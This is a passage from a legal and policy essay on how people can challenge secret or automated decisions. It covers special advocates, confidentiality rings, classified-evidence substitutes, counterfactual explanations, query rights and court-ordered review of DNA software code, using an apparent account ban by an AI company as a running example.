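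Officials must review each match individually, using clear and objective criteria, and must look for discrimination as well as mistakes. If the review leaves no grounds for reasonable suspicion, they may not pass on the passenger's data. The unit must document both the automated scan and the human review so that others can verify that they were lawful. When the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result where appropriate. They may never make a decision that seriously affects someone based only on the software's result.

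The court also excluded self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. Part of its reasoning was textual, since criteria that keep changing are not pre-determined. The court was also concerned that it may be impossible to find out why such a system produced a match. An official would then have no reasoning to check, and a passenger could not effectively argue in court that the result was discriminatory. The ruling leaves some doubt about models that do not change after training. The textual argument against them is weaker because their criteria are fixed, but these models can be just as hard to explain.

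How much the passenger can see depends on the stage of the case. While the authorities are handling it, they need not reveal the criteria or the programs that apply them, but they must make sure the passenger can understand how both work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the case goes to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is under threat.

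The court did not say how someone can understand criteria without knowing what they are. An authority could perhaps explain that its software compares routes, payment methods and booking times with patterns from earlier smuggling cases, that the passenger's booking matched one of these patterns, and that an officer agreed. This would describe the method only in general terms, so smugglers would still not know which combinations to avoid.

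In *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Evelien Brouwer doubts that such information is enough. She asks how a person refused boarding can allege that the screening was discriminatory, or estimate their chances in court, without knowing the criteria. Criteria that look neutral can still disadvantage one group. Her example is the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities' automated risk assessment used dual nationality as well as apparently neutral details such as postcodes.

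Brouwer's objection is strongest before a case reaches court, and in cases where the criteria stay secret even in court for reasons of state security. Otherwise, a passenger who sues can eventually see the criteria. That may still not be enough to prove indirect discrimination, which usually requires figures on how often the software picks out members of different groups, and a passenger has only one booking to examine. The unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national supervisory authority can investigate them too, so both are better placed to compare those rates.

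### Who checks that secrecy is necessary

If the authorities alone decided when an exception for state security applied, a flagged party would have little protection. The court addressed this in *ZZ* (2013), after the United Kingdom had excluded an EU citizen on security grounds. According to Verfassungsblog's summary, the state must prove that full disclosure would compromise its security, and an independent authority must verify the claim. The court also held that the person must in any event learn the essence of the grounds, though the evidence can stay secret.

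Companies are more likely to invoke trade secrets. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, and Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice interpreted the right to information in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun and Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. She asked Dun and Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and it argued that trade secrets limited what it had to tell her.

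The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she would not be able to understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If a firm believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not pre-empt that decision with a general ban on access to trade secrets.

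A counterfactual explanation of an abuse alert could help attackers evade the monitor, so the monitor's operator would have a stronger case than a lender for withholding it. Under the court's approach, the operator would have to make that case to an independent body.

It isn't clear that log4j could rely on these rights. The regulation would have to apply to the dispute, the decision would have to be fully automated, and losing the account would have to affect the researcher as significantly as a legal decision could. Human review is an important protection for air passengers, but under the second condition, a company that adds genuine human review to its bans may no longer have to explain how the automated part works.

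Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap because it also covers decisions in which people take part. It requires the organisation that used an AI system to give an affected person, on request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

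The list includes certain uses of AI in policing, border control, employment and credit scoring. It has no category for an AI company monitoring its own customers for abuse, and the credit-scoring category exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so many bank and platform alerts probably fall outside Article 86. Other laws can also restrict the right. The right was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Since the right depends on a system being high-risk, it may be of little use before then.

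### A ladder of disclosure

An operator can give a partial explanation. The table lists what it could disclose, roughly from least to most sensitive.

| Level | What the flagged party learns | What the party can then argue |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | What the operator has done, such as closing an account | The measure is too harsh |
| Rule | Which provision the party is supposed to have broken | The provision does not forbid this |
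| Alleged conduct | What the party is supposed to have done, when and to what | It did not happen, someone else did it, or it was innocent |
| Evidence | The log entries, messages or files behind the allegation | The records are incomplete, forged or misread |
| Method | The signals, thresholds and model that produced the alert | The monitor is unreliable or biased |
| Source | The person or organisation that supplied information | The source is mistaken or dishonest |

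The minimum disclosure required by *AF* covers only the alleged conduct. *Ligue des droits humains* requires a general account of the method at an early stage, but disclosure of the evidence and the criteria themselves only in court. log4j learned the consequence and, from the words "Cyber Abuse", roughly which rule was at issue, but not the alleged conduct. That information would have been the most useful for an appeal, and operators can often disclose it without revealing their methods or sources.

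Two notices to log4j, both invented, show how much depends on this level. A vague notice might read:

> Our systems detected repeated activity on your account associated with exploiting computer systems. After a review, we concluded that this activity seriously violated our cyber abuse policy, so we have closed your account.

A specific notice might read:

> On 20 October 2026, between 14:00 and 16:30 UTC, a Codex session on your account wrote and ran a program to take full control of a Samsung television. We concluded that the television belonged to someone who had not agreed to this. Our policy forbids access to a device without its owner's permission. We closed your account without a warning because the session used the program on a working device.

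The vague notice resembles the accusation against AE. "Repeated", "associated with" and "serious" make the charge sound weightier, but log4j still wouldn't know what to disprove. The researcher could only deny ever having abused the service, which a guilty user would also do.

With the specific notice, log4j could look up what happened that afternoon. If somebody else had used the account, login records might show it. If Codex had done something different, log4j could provide the session's files. If the television was the researcher's own, a receipt and a photograph of the serial number would contradict OpenAI's conclusion about who owned it. log4j could also accept the facts and argue that a warning would have been enough. OpenAI could check most of these answers, so its reviewer would have better evidence than how sincere the appeal sounded.

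The specific notice doesn't reveal whether a classifier, an analyst or an outsider flagged the session, which signals counted, or how close other sessions came to the threshold. A real intruder would learn that OpenAI had noticed this session, but not how it did so.

A specific gist is harder to write when the details point to an informant. Suppose log4j had described the program to two people in a private chat, and one of them reported it to OpenAI. A notice that mentioned the chat would narrow the source to those two. If the tip had led OpenAI to the session in its own logs, OpenAI could cite the session and leave out the chat. If OpenAI had only the tip, it could say "in October" and describe the program without saying how it knew. log4j could still prove ownership of the television, but would find it much harder to show that someone else had been using the account.

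If even that would expose the informant, a court applying *AF* would make the government either disclose more or stop relying on the allegation. But in an internal appeal, OpenAI could keep the ban in place without disclosing more.

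## Who can speak for a party that may not see the evidence

When a court relies on closed material, someone other than the excluded party has to answer it. In Britain this is usually a special advocate. Parliament first provided for special advocates in immigration cases. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended their use to ordinary civil claims involving national security, after the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges could not introduce closed hearings into damages claims on their own authority. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a former High Court judge, reviewed the Act's first five years in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), which describes the advocates' work in detail.

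### How a special advocate works

The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints the advocate, even when the government is the opponent. The excluded party can ask for a particular person, but officials first run a "taint check" to see whether the advocate learned anything in earlier closed cases that they might accidentally reveal when talking to the party. The check can take weeks, and an advocate with experience of the same subject is more likely to fail it. The advocate represents the party's interests, but the two do not have the usual lawyer-client relationship.

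Until the government serves the closed material, the advocate can talk freely with the party and the party's own lawyers. Neither the party nor the advocate knows the secret case yet, so the advocate has to ask about anything that might matter. If there are two advocates, the government sometimes serves the material on only one, and the other can keep talking to the party.

The advocate then reads the material and can ask the government to search its files for more. To get as much as possible to the party, the advocate next lists the passages the party ought to see, and the government responds to each one. The two sides settle many of these by rewording a sentence, removing a name or agreeing on a gist, and the judge rules on the rest.

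The judge must let the government withhold any material that would damage national security if disclosed, unless withholding it would breach the right to a fair trial. If the judge refuses permission, the government can still keep the material secret, but the judge can stop the government from relying on it. If the material would have helped the other side, the judge can also make the government concede the point. The government told Ouseley that it had never withheld material after a judge refused permission.

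In the closed hearing, the advocate can cross-examine the government's witnesses, call evidence and argue about what the judge should infer from the evidence. Special advocates rarely call evidence. Ouseley found one case in which they had called expert witnesses, and none in which any other witness had given evidence for a claimant in closed session.

Once the advocate has the closed material, the party can still write to the advocate, who may reply only to acknowledge the letter. The advocate normally needs the court's permission to say anything more, and the court shows the proposed message to the government, which can object. Even a harmless question may therefore reveal the advocate's thinking to the government. The advocate and the government often agree on messages without going to court. The advocate can also use a confidential channel, in which officials outside the government's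 litigation team check the message.

The restriction continues after the case. The judge writes an open judgment for everyone and, where necessary, a closed one that the party never sees. An advocate who thinks the closed reasoning is wrong can ask for permission to advise the party to appeal, but does not always get it, and may not reveal any secret grounds.

### What an advocate cannot supply

An invented case shows how far this arrangement can help. A government department ends a security consultant's contract, and she challenges the decision in court. The department tells her only that it has concerns about unauthorised access to computer systems. According to the closed file, someone used her laptop at 21:40 on 14 March to copy files from the server of a company called Northgate. The evidence is a connection log and a report from an informant at the company.

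The special advocate may find much to challenge in the evidence. The log might identify only an internet address that forty people in her building share. The informant might be repeating what a colleague said, or might give a time that differs from the one in the log. The advocate could also argue that the department can safely disclose the date, because it appears in both the log and the informant's report.

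But suppose the log and the informant are both right. The consultant did copy the files, because Northgate had hired her to find out whether an intruder could. She has the signed authorisation at home. The closed file doesn't mention it, and the advocate has no reason to think it exists. Cross-examining the department's witnesses could even hurt her case by confirming that she was using the laptop.

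The advocate might still learn of the authorisation. If the consultant gave a full list of her clients at the start, Northgate will be on it. Otherwise, the advocate could press the department to ask Northgate, or seek permission to ask the consultant. Asking her "Did you work for Northgate in March?" would reveal the allegation, so a broader question would be safer, such as "Which companies have hired you to test their systems in the past three years?" According to Ouseley, an advocate can get approval for questions that direct a claimant to an issue without harming national security.

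An alibi is harder to obtain this way. Suppose the consultant was at a wedding on 14 March and a colleague had borrowed her laptop. Asking her only about that evening would reveal the date. She could be asked about every evening in March to hide it, but few people can account for a whole month, and she would not know which evening's witnesses to look for. If the department had to give her the minimum required by *AF*, she would learn the date and could provide the wedding photographs herself.

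Secrecy can also discourage a party from giving evidence. As Ouseley pointed out, a claimant who testifies may face cross-examination by opponents who hold closed evidence that seems to contradict her. She will not get the chance to explain the contradiction, even if she could.

### The 2022 review

The courts received 54 applications to use closed procedures between June 2013 and June 2018, 35 in England and Wales and 19 in Northern Ireland, and refused very few. Most of the damages claims in England and Wales concerned alleged British conduct abroad, in places such as Libya and Iraq. Of the other cases, 11 were about passports or travel documents that the government had cancelled or refused. No damages claim went to a full trial, and nearly all settled. The government won some of the challenges to official decisions and lost others.

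Ouseley concluded that the Act was working broadly as Parliament had intended, and that both sides had benefited. One of his examples is the Campaign Against Arms Trade's challenge to the licensing of arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The campaign won in the Court of Appeal because closed material rebutted the courts' usual presumption that officials have acted properly. Its barrister, Martin Chamberlain, thought the claim would probably have failed without a closed procedure. Chamberlain has since become a judge, and he ruled that Fahad Ansari was not entitled to a gist.

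The government had asked Ouseley only how the procedure worked, so an objection from the law reform group JUSTICE that closed procedures are inherently unfair was outside his remit. He invited the lawyers who represent excluded parties to contribute, but those in England and Wales sent nothing. On several points, such as delays in legal aid, he took their silence as a sign that the problem was not serious, though they may have been too busy to reply. Because no damages claim went to trial, the review also offers little evidence of how well an advocate can test a secret case at a full trial.

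The special advocates gave a great deal of evidence. Their training had almost stopped during the five years, and their support office was short of lawyers. Ministers had promised them a searchable database of closed judgments for finding earlier rulings on what the government must disclose, but it fell out of use soon after officials created it. The judiciary had set up a paper library in a secure part of the Royal Courts of Justice in London, but Ouseley visited it and found that no special advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it. In Northern Ireland, advocates had to make appointments to read closed material at remote government sites.

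The advocates also accused government lawyers of withholding whole documents by default and leaving them to argue for each part's release. This does the most harm at the start, when the party can still speak freely to the advocate but has little to respond to. The government replied that advocates caused delays by asking for too much. Ouseley did not decide who was right, but he agreed that the advocates needed far better support, most urgently in Northern Ireland.

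His other main concern was settlement. Damages claims tended to settle after the arguments about disclosure had finished but before the government had to hand anything over. By then the government and the special advocate knew how strong the secret case was, but the party's own lawyers did not. The government routinely objected to the advocate attending mediation. Ouseley recommended that advocates be able to attend and tell the government's team privately if it was misrepresenting the closed evidence.

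Parliament had required a review as soon as reasonably practicable after June 2018, but Ouseley was not appointed until February 2021, and the government did not respond until 29 May 2024. According to the Law Gazette, 25 special advocates had told the Attorney General the month before that they would take no new appointments until the government dealt with the system's defects. Sixteen of them were King's Counsel, the senior rank of barrister.

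The Ministry of Justice's response, *Closed material procedure* (2024), accepted most of the 20 recommendations at least in part. It promised more training, an office in Belfast, and two databases, one of full closed judgments and one of summaries, but gave no dates for the databases. It rejected four proposed changes to court rules, including the one on mediation. Ouseley had advised that taint checks need not be automatic, but the government insisted on one for every appointment.

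The government argued that people who know secrets should not take part in discussions in an unsecured room, which is a real difficulty. It also argued that mediation deals only with open matters, but this does not answer Ouseley's objection that, even if nobody mentions the closed evidence, only one side knows how strong that evidence is when making or accepting an offer.

In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024), a leading special advocate, called the response underwhelming after such a long wait. On 1 July almost everyone on the list of special advocates wrote to the Attorney General to express disappointment, according to a UK Human Rights Blog post (2024), which adds that the government had not consulted them. There has been some progress since. In spring 2026 the Government Legal Department's *Apply to the Advocate General's Panel of Northern Ireland Special Advocates* invited junior lawyers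 to join the panel and said support staff would work from new premises in Northern Ireland.

### A lawyer of the party's own choosing

A court could instead let the party's own lawyer see the secret evidence, on condition that the lawyer keeps it from the client. British lawyers call this a confidentiality ring. The consultant's lawyer might already know about the Northgate contract, and could still discuss everything except the secret evidence with the consultant.

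British judges had not used confidentiality rings for national security material under the 2013 Act, and Ouseley thought they were right. In a ring, the client still cannot respond to the secret evidence, and the client's own lawyer has to hide it from them. A lawyer who talks to the client every week may reveal a secret through a silence or an odd question, or come under pressure to disclose it. The lawyer also needs security clearance, and being refused it could be professionally embarrassing.

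The first of these objections applies to special advocates too. A confidentiality ring carries a greater risk of a leak, but American courts have accepted that risk in some cases. When prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenged their detention, their lawyers could obtain clearance and read classified evidence in a secure room, though they could not discuss it with their clients.

### A tribunal that investigates for itself

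Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about surveillance and can demand secret records. It can appoint a lawyer, called Counsel to the Tribunal, to make the arguments that an excluded party would make. The lawyer owes a duty to the tribunal, not to that party.

In 2026 the tribunal used this arrangement in claims by Apple and several campaign groups about technical capability notices, which require a company to keep the technical means to help with surveillance. The Home Secretary refused to confirm or deny that she had given Apple one. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), divided the hearing into three parts. All the parties attended the first. The campaign groups had to leave for the second, and Apple also had to leave for the third. Counsel to the Tribunal, Jason Beer, argued in support of whichever parties were absent.

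On 19 November the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice, as the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) reports. The government's claim to secrecy failed on that point, but it is hard to tell how much Beer's closed arguments contributed, because Apple and the campaign groups had also argued in open court that the notice was already apparent from public information. The dispute suited this model because it was about whether secrecy was justified and did not depend on a fact that only an excluded party knew. In the consultant's case, a tribunal could question Northgate itself, but only if it thought to ask whether the company had authorised her work.

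### Substitutes for secret evidence

In American criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve a substitute for classified evidence. Congress passed it partly because defendants could escape trial by threatening to reveal secrets in court. When the prosecution has to give the defence classified documents, it can ask the judge for permission to delete passages, provide a summary instead or admit the facts that the documents would tend to prove. If the defence wants to use classified information at trial, the judge first holds a hearing on whether it is relevant and admissible. The prosecution can again propose a summary or an admission, which the judge must accept if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to make a defence as the classified information would.

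In the consultant's case, prosecutors might hold a secret message from the informant that mentions Northgate's permission. They could withhold the message but admit that Northgate had authorised a test of its server in March. She would lose very little, because she needs the authorisation for her defence but probably not the informant's identity.

If the judge finds the substitute inadequate and the Attorney General still refuses to disclose the original, the defendant is not allowed to reveal it. The judge then normally dismisses the charges, but can choose a lesser sanction, such as dropping one charge or excluding a witness. As under *AF*, the government must disclose the secret or give up some or all of its case.

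The jury must also base its verdict on evidence that the defendant has seen. In *United States v. Abu Ali* (2008), prosecutors showed the jury complete versions of classified communications, while the defendant saw only redacted ones. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that this violated his right to confront the evidence against him, but upheld his conviction because the other evidence was so strong.

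At the disclosure stage, the Act allows the judge to examine the prosecution's proposed cuts without the defence present. A judge who doesn't know what the defence will be may approve cutting a detail that would have supported it. Defence lawyers can reduce this risk by explaining their case to the judge in private. The Act applies only to criminal prosecutions, so it does not help travellers on the No Fly List or customers who have lost an account.

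### Leaving the evidence out

A court can also exclude evidence that one side may not see, as it does under Britain's older rule, public interest immunity. A minister certifies that disclosing a document would harm the public interest, and a judge weighs that harm against the needs of justice. If the claim succeeds, neither side can use the document. Ouseley knew of no case in which a court had weighed these interests and ordered the government to disclose national security material.

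Excluding secret evidence tends to hurt the side that has to prove its case. If the department had to justify its treatment of the consultant and all its evidence were secret, it would lose. Ministers said they wanted the 2013 Act because they were having to settle claims they could have defended with secret evidence. But the Campaign Against Arms Trade had to prove that the government had acted unlawfully, and the evidence that helped the campaign would probably have been inadmissible.

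European courts have dealt with a related problem in cases where defendants could see some of the evidence but not how the authorities had obtained it. In 2020 French police secretly installed software on phones sold by EncroChat, an encrypted messaging service, and copied users' messages. France classified the technical details as a defence secret. German prosecutors obtained the data on users in Germany and charged a man known as M.N. with drug offences.

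A Berlin court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether this was lawful. On 30 April 2024, the Court of Justice ruled (C-670/22) that prosecutors could request the data even if nobody could yet verify its integrity because the method was secret, as long as the later trial was fair. A criminal court must disregard evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. The Court of Justice left the national courts to apply this test to M.N.

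The ruling does not require the police to reveal their method in every case. A defendant who has the full set of messages can often explain what they mean, or show that someone else was using the phone. The method matters more if the defendant claims that messages are missing or altered, or that the software attributed them to the wrong person.

Turkish courts did not allow even this much in the case behind *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in September 2023. They sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, to more than six years in prison for belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because the authorities said he had used a messaging app called ByLock. Turkey's intelligence service had obtained the app's server data, and the courts treated use of ByLock as almost enough by itself to prove membership. Yalçınkaya never received the raw data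 about him, and the courts did not respond to his request for an independent examination of it.

The European court accepted that raw data could be withheld for good reasons. But the Turkish courts had given none and had provided the defendant no other way to challenge the data's accuracy, so the European court found that his trial had been unfair. It also found that the Turkish courts had stretched the criminal law by treating use of the ByLock app as proof of guilt. It did not rule that ByLock evidence was always inadmissible.

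In December 2017, Turkish prosecutors announced that 11,480 phone numbers had been wrongly linked to ByLock because other apps had redirected those phones to its servers without their owners' knowledge. No advocate could have found that mistake by reading a list of supposed users, because finding it required examining the technical records.

### What each model gives the party

| Model | What the representative sees | Whom the representative may speak to | Who pays the representative |
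|---|---|---|---|
| Special advocate | The closed material | The party, freely until the closed material arrives and then only with permission | The state |
| Party's own cleared lawyer | The secret evidence that the court releases to the lawyer | The party throughout, except about the secrets | The party or legal aid, unless the lawyer works for free |
| Counsel to the Tribunal | The secret evidence before the tribunal | The tribunal, and the party about open matters only | The tribunal |
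| Approved substitute | The substitute, and sometimes the original if the lawyer has clearance | The defendant, about the substitute | The defendant or public funds |
| Exclusion | Only evidence that the party may also see | The party, about everything | The party or legal aid |

A party with a free special advocate must still pay ordinary lawyers for the open part of the case. The Solicitors Journal's *Court of Appeal rules SIAC has no power to award costs* reports a 2026 ruling on the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which reviews citizenship refusals based on secret evidence. Under the ruling, the commission cannot order the Home Secretary to pay an applicant's legal costs, even if the applicant wins or the Home Secretary withdraws the decision. The dispute began with an applicant known as FGF, who took no part in the Home Secretary's court challenge over those costs for lack of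 funding.

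## Testing a monitor without opening it

An advocate who reads the secret file can dispute the evidence behind an alert, but usually can't tell whether the software that raised it works properly. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on automated decisions by US government agencies, lists several ways such a system can fail. Its developers may have trained it on inaccurate or biased data, or its rules may not match the law it is supposed to apply. The record it holds on a person may be wrong. An official may misread its output. A system based on probabilities will also make some mistakes even when none of these things goes wrong.

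Outsiders can look for these failures in four ways while the operator keeps its method from the public.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The data on the flagged party | A change to the data that would have prevented the alert |
| Query right | Altered versions of the data, chosen by the flagged party | The monitor's result for each version |
| Expert inspection | The source code and development records, under a court order | An expert's report on errors |
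| Cryptographic proof | A rule the operator fixed in advance, and the data on the flagged party | A proof that this rule produced the alert |

All of these tests work best on the version of the monitor that raised the alert. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies keep enough records, including the parameters a model learned in training, to reproduce any challenged decision.

### The smallest change that would have prevented the alert

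Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised counterfactual explanations in 2017. In formal terms, x is the data on the flagged account and f is the monitor, with f(x) = 1 for an alert and f(x) = 0 for none. A function d(x, x′) measures how far an altered version x′ is from the original. The counterfactual x* is the closest version that would not have caused an alert:

> x* = the x′ with the smallest d(x, x′), among all x′ for which f(x′) = 0

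A search program can find x* by feeding altered data to the monitor and recording the results, so nobody has to work out what happens inside.

Suppose a monitor gives an account two points for each request about exploit code in a week and five points for each device the account connects to. It subtracts 20 points if the company has verified the account holder as a security professional. A score of 40 or more triggers an alert. An unverified user who made 14 requests and connected to three devices scores 28 + 15 = 43. To compare different kinds of change, the operator divides a change in requests by ten and a change in devices by two, which are the typical differences between accounts, and counts a change in verification as 1.

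| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 requests instead of 14 | 39 | 0.2 |
| Two devices instead of three | 38 | 0.5 |
| Verified instead of unverified | 23 | 1 |

The operator would therefore tell her that 12 requests would not have caused an alert. If the operator had counted steps instead, removing one device or verifying her would have been the smallest change. The explanation depends on how the operator chooses to measure distance, and no measure is obviously right.

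Suppose the three devices were really one of the user's televisions, whose network address changed twice that week. Her correct score is 28 + 5 = 33, so there should have been no alert. The explanation about requests is true but gives her no hint of the mistake. If the operator had mentioned three devices, she would have noticed the mistake at once.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (August 2026), Huang and Grote use a similar case to argue that these explanations are a poor basis for a challenge. A bank refuses a woman a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. She would discover the error if the bank told her what debt-to-income ratio would have qualified her, but it might instead mention another change that would also have got her the loan. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be simpler and more reliable. For a flagged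 account, the equivalent is to tell the account holder what conduct is alleged.

Huang and Grote argue more broadly that a challenge requires different explanations from recourse (getting a better decision next time). Explanations for recourse need to identify changes the person can make, while those for a challenge may involve characteristics that nobody can change at will, such as race or age. In one of their examples, a job applicant called Kenji would have succeeded with one more year of experience, or if he were white. A program looking for the smallest change might report only the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should also be able to rely on the fact that he would have succeeded if he were white.

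Because many such statements can be true of the same decision, an organisation can choose one that doesn't embarrass it. Checking them all takes a lot of work, because some characteristics may affect the decision only in combination. For example, a hiring model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten suspect characteristics, each with one alternative, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

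The flagged party may also need specialist knowledge to see why an explanation matters. A hospital's model predicts that a man is at risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. He can contest the prediction only if he knows that the usual link between the two is a lack of iron, and that his blood disorder, thalassaemia, tends to cause too much iron. People flagged for their own work are often better able to judge an explanation. The recruiter who lost a ChatGPT account, for example, would have recognised the suspect texts as candidates' résumés.

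Huang and Grote ask only that the information be good enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision, but single explanations often fail to meet even that standard. They suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the field.

### Letting the flagged party ask the questions

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, March 2026) proposes making this idea a legal right. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the system. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of the original data and would receive a score for each, with a margin of uncertainty and a ranking against other people. The organisation would have to use the version of the system that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour.

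The user with the television could resubmit her week's data with one device instead of three. If the alert disappeared, that would prove the device count decided the result. She would still have to show that there was only one device.

The method also shows when a system responds to details that shouldn't matter. In Stewart's invented example, a hiring system gives a 58-year-old engineer a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises it to 0.71. Under the proposal, she would have grounds for an appeal if a change like this reversed the outcome or shifted her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. The employer would then have to justify the difference. A user flagged for cyber abuse could similarly replace "exploit" with "proof of concept" throughout a request. If the alert disappeared, the monitor would seem to be reacting to the word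 rather than to what the user was doing, unless the operator could show that the two terms meant different things in that context.

An organisation could cheat by making the test copy behave better than the live system. Stewart compares this to carmakers' cheating on emissions tests, and proposes surprise audits and penalties. For fraud detection, abuse prevention and national security, Stewart rejects direct access because repeated queries could help people evade the monitor. Licensed representatives, regulators or other neutral parties would run the tests instead. Under this plan, log4j would probably not get 50 queries of OpenAI's classifier, but a regulator might test it on behalf of users in general.

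In support of the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in fields including employment, housing, credit and policing. Of these, 120 had ended by the time of the study. Claimants with no access to evidence about the system won 1 of 11 cases. Those with partial access, such as to its outputs or to patterns in aggregate data, won 56 of 58, and those with full access won 45 of 51. All six losses with full access were against online platforms, and the paper attributes them to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

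According to the abstract, the gap "almost certainly reflects selection effects". Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never sue. Claimants who get access and find nothing may drop their cases before a court rules. Judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong, so the claim's strength may explain both the access and the victory. Stewart therefore uses the figures to show where challenges fail, and does not claim that access would have won the lost cases.

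The paper's classification of cases adds to the problem. Stewart did all the coding alone, and in borderline cases recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. Claimants with strong cases can usually be more specific, so this rule may have produced some of the link between access and success.

The group without access is also very small, and some of its members lost for other reasons. According to the paper's appendix, arbitration clauses ended three of those cases, all against Uber or Lyft. The appendix also lists three other losing cases as having no access, although the main text counts them as having it. By the appendix's count, claimants without access won 1 of 14 cases, or 7%. These corrections barely change the percentage, but it is based on very few cases. So is the finding that all four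 claimants who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. The better argument for a query right, which Stewart also makes, is that it is unfair for someone's ability to test a decision to depend on whether they can afford a lawsuit.

### An expert under a court order

Queries show how a system responds to particular inputs, but an expert who reads the source code can find errors that no test input triggered. Courts have dealt with this problem mainly in cases about DNA-matching software. That software analyses evidence rather than watching conduct, but a defendant faces the same difficulty with its secret method as someone a monitor has flagged.

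In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court considered a DNA analysis program called TrueAllele. Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City and found a revolver and a ski mask along his escape route. Some of the DNA samples were too poor for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program linked Pickett to both objects. TrueAllele estimates how much more probable the DNA data are if a suspect contributed to a sample than if an unrelated person did. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code so that they could challenge the program at a hearing on whether scientists generally accept the method.

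Cybergenetics considered the code a trade secret. Its founder, Mark Perlin, told the court that the code had about 170,000 lines, and that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The company offered an inspection at a time and place of its choosing, under supervision and on camera. Pickett's expert could take notes only by hand and would automatically owe $1,000,000 for a breach. The expert, systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, replied that he would also need to run the code and consult specialists in other fields.

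The court ruled for Pickett on 3 February 2021. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need for the code may have it under a protective order, which limits who can see it and what they can do with it. The same applies to test records, bug reports and change logs. The judges noted that prosecutors had offered many validation studies, in which researchers run a program on samples whose contributors they already know. But nobody outside the company had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Upturn, an organisation that works on fairness in technology, added that the version used against Pickett was newer than every study cited.

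The judges had reason to expect that a review might find a problem. New York City's medical examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in 2010. According to *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), the office refused for more than five years to let defence experts review the code, even under a protective order, while using the program in over 1,300 criminal cases. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that in July 2016 federal judge Valerie Caproni decided the code was relevant in a gun possession case. The Clarkson University project page *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* explains that Adams reviewed the code and found a hidden function that discarded data in certain circumstances, contrary to the method the laboratory had described in testimony and publications.

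Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, tested the function on 439 samples from the laboratory's own validation study, and 104 (23.7%) triggered it. The function made the program more likely to implicate people whose DNA was not in the sample.

ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the protective order barred the lawyers and experts from discussing or sharing the code. Defendants in other cases therefore could not make full use of the review until late 2017, when Caproni lifted the order at ProPublica's request.

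New York's highest court reached the opposite result from New Jersey's in a murder case that also involved TrueAllele. Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), writing for the court in *People v Wakefield*, held that the defendant had no right to the source code. The court relied on about 25 validation studies, including four that laboratories had conducted independently. It also noted that the defence had called no expert at the hearing on the program's reliability. However, Stewart's appendix lists a New York case called *People v. Wakefield* as a win for the claimant, with full access to the code of a different program, FST.

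Validation studies have an advantage over reading code because they measure how often the whole program gets the answer right, whatever the cause of its errors. But the results apply only to the version and the kinds of sample tested. The developers of FST changed their program after validating it, so Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of those changes separately in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)*. A court that relies on validation instead of inspecting the code should at least ask whether the tested version is the one that produced the evidence.

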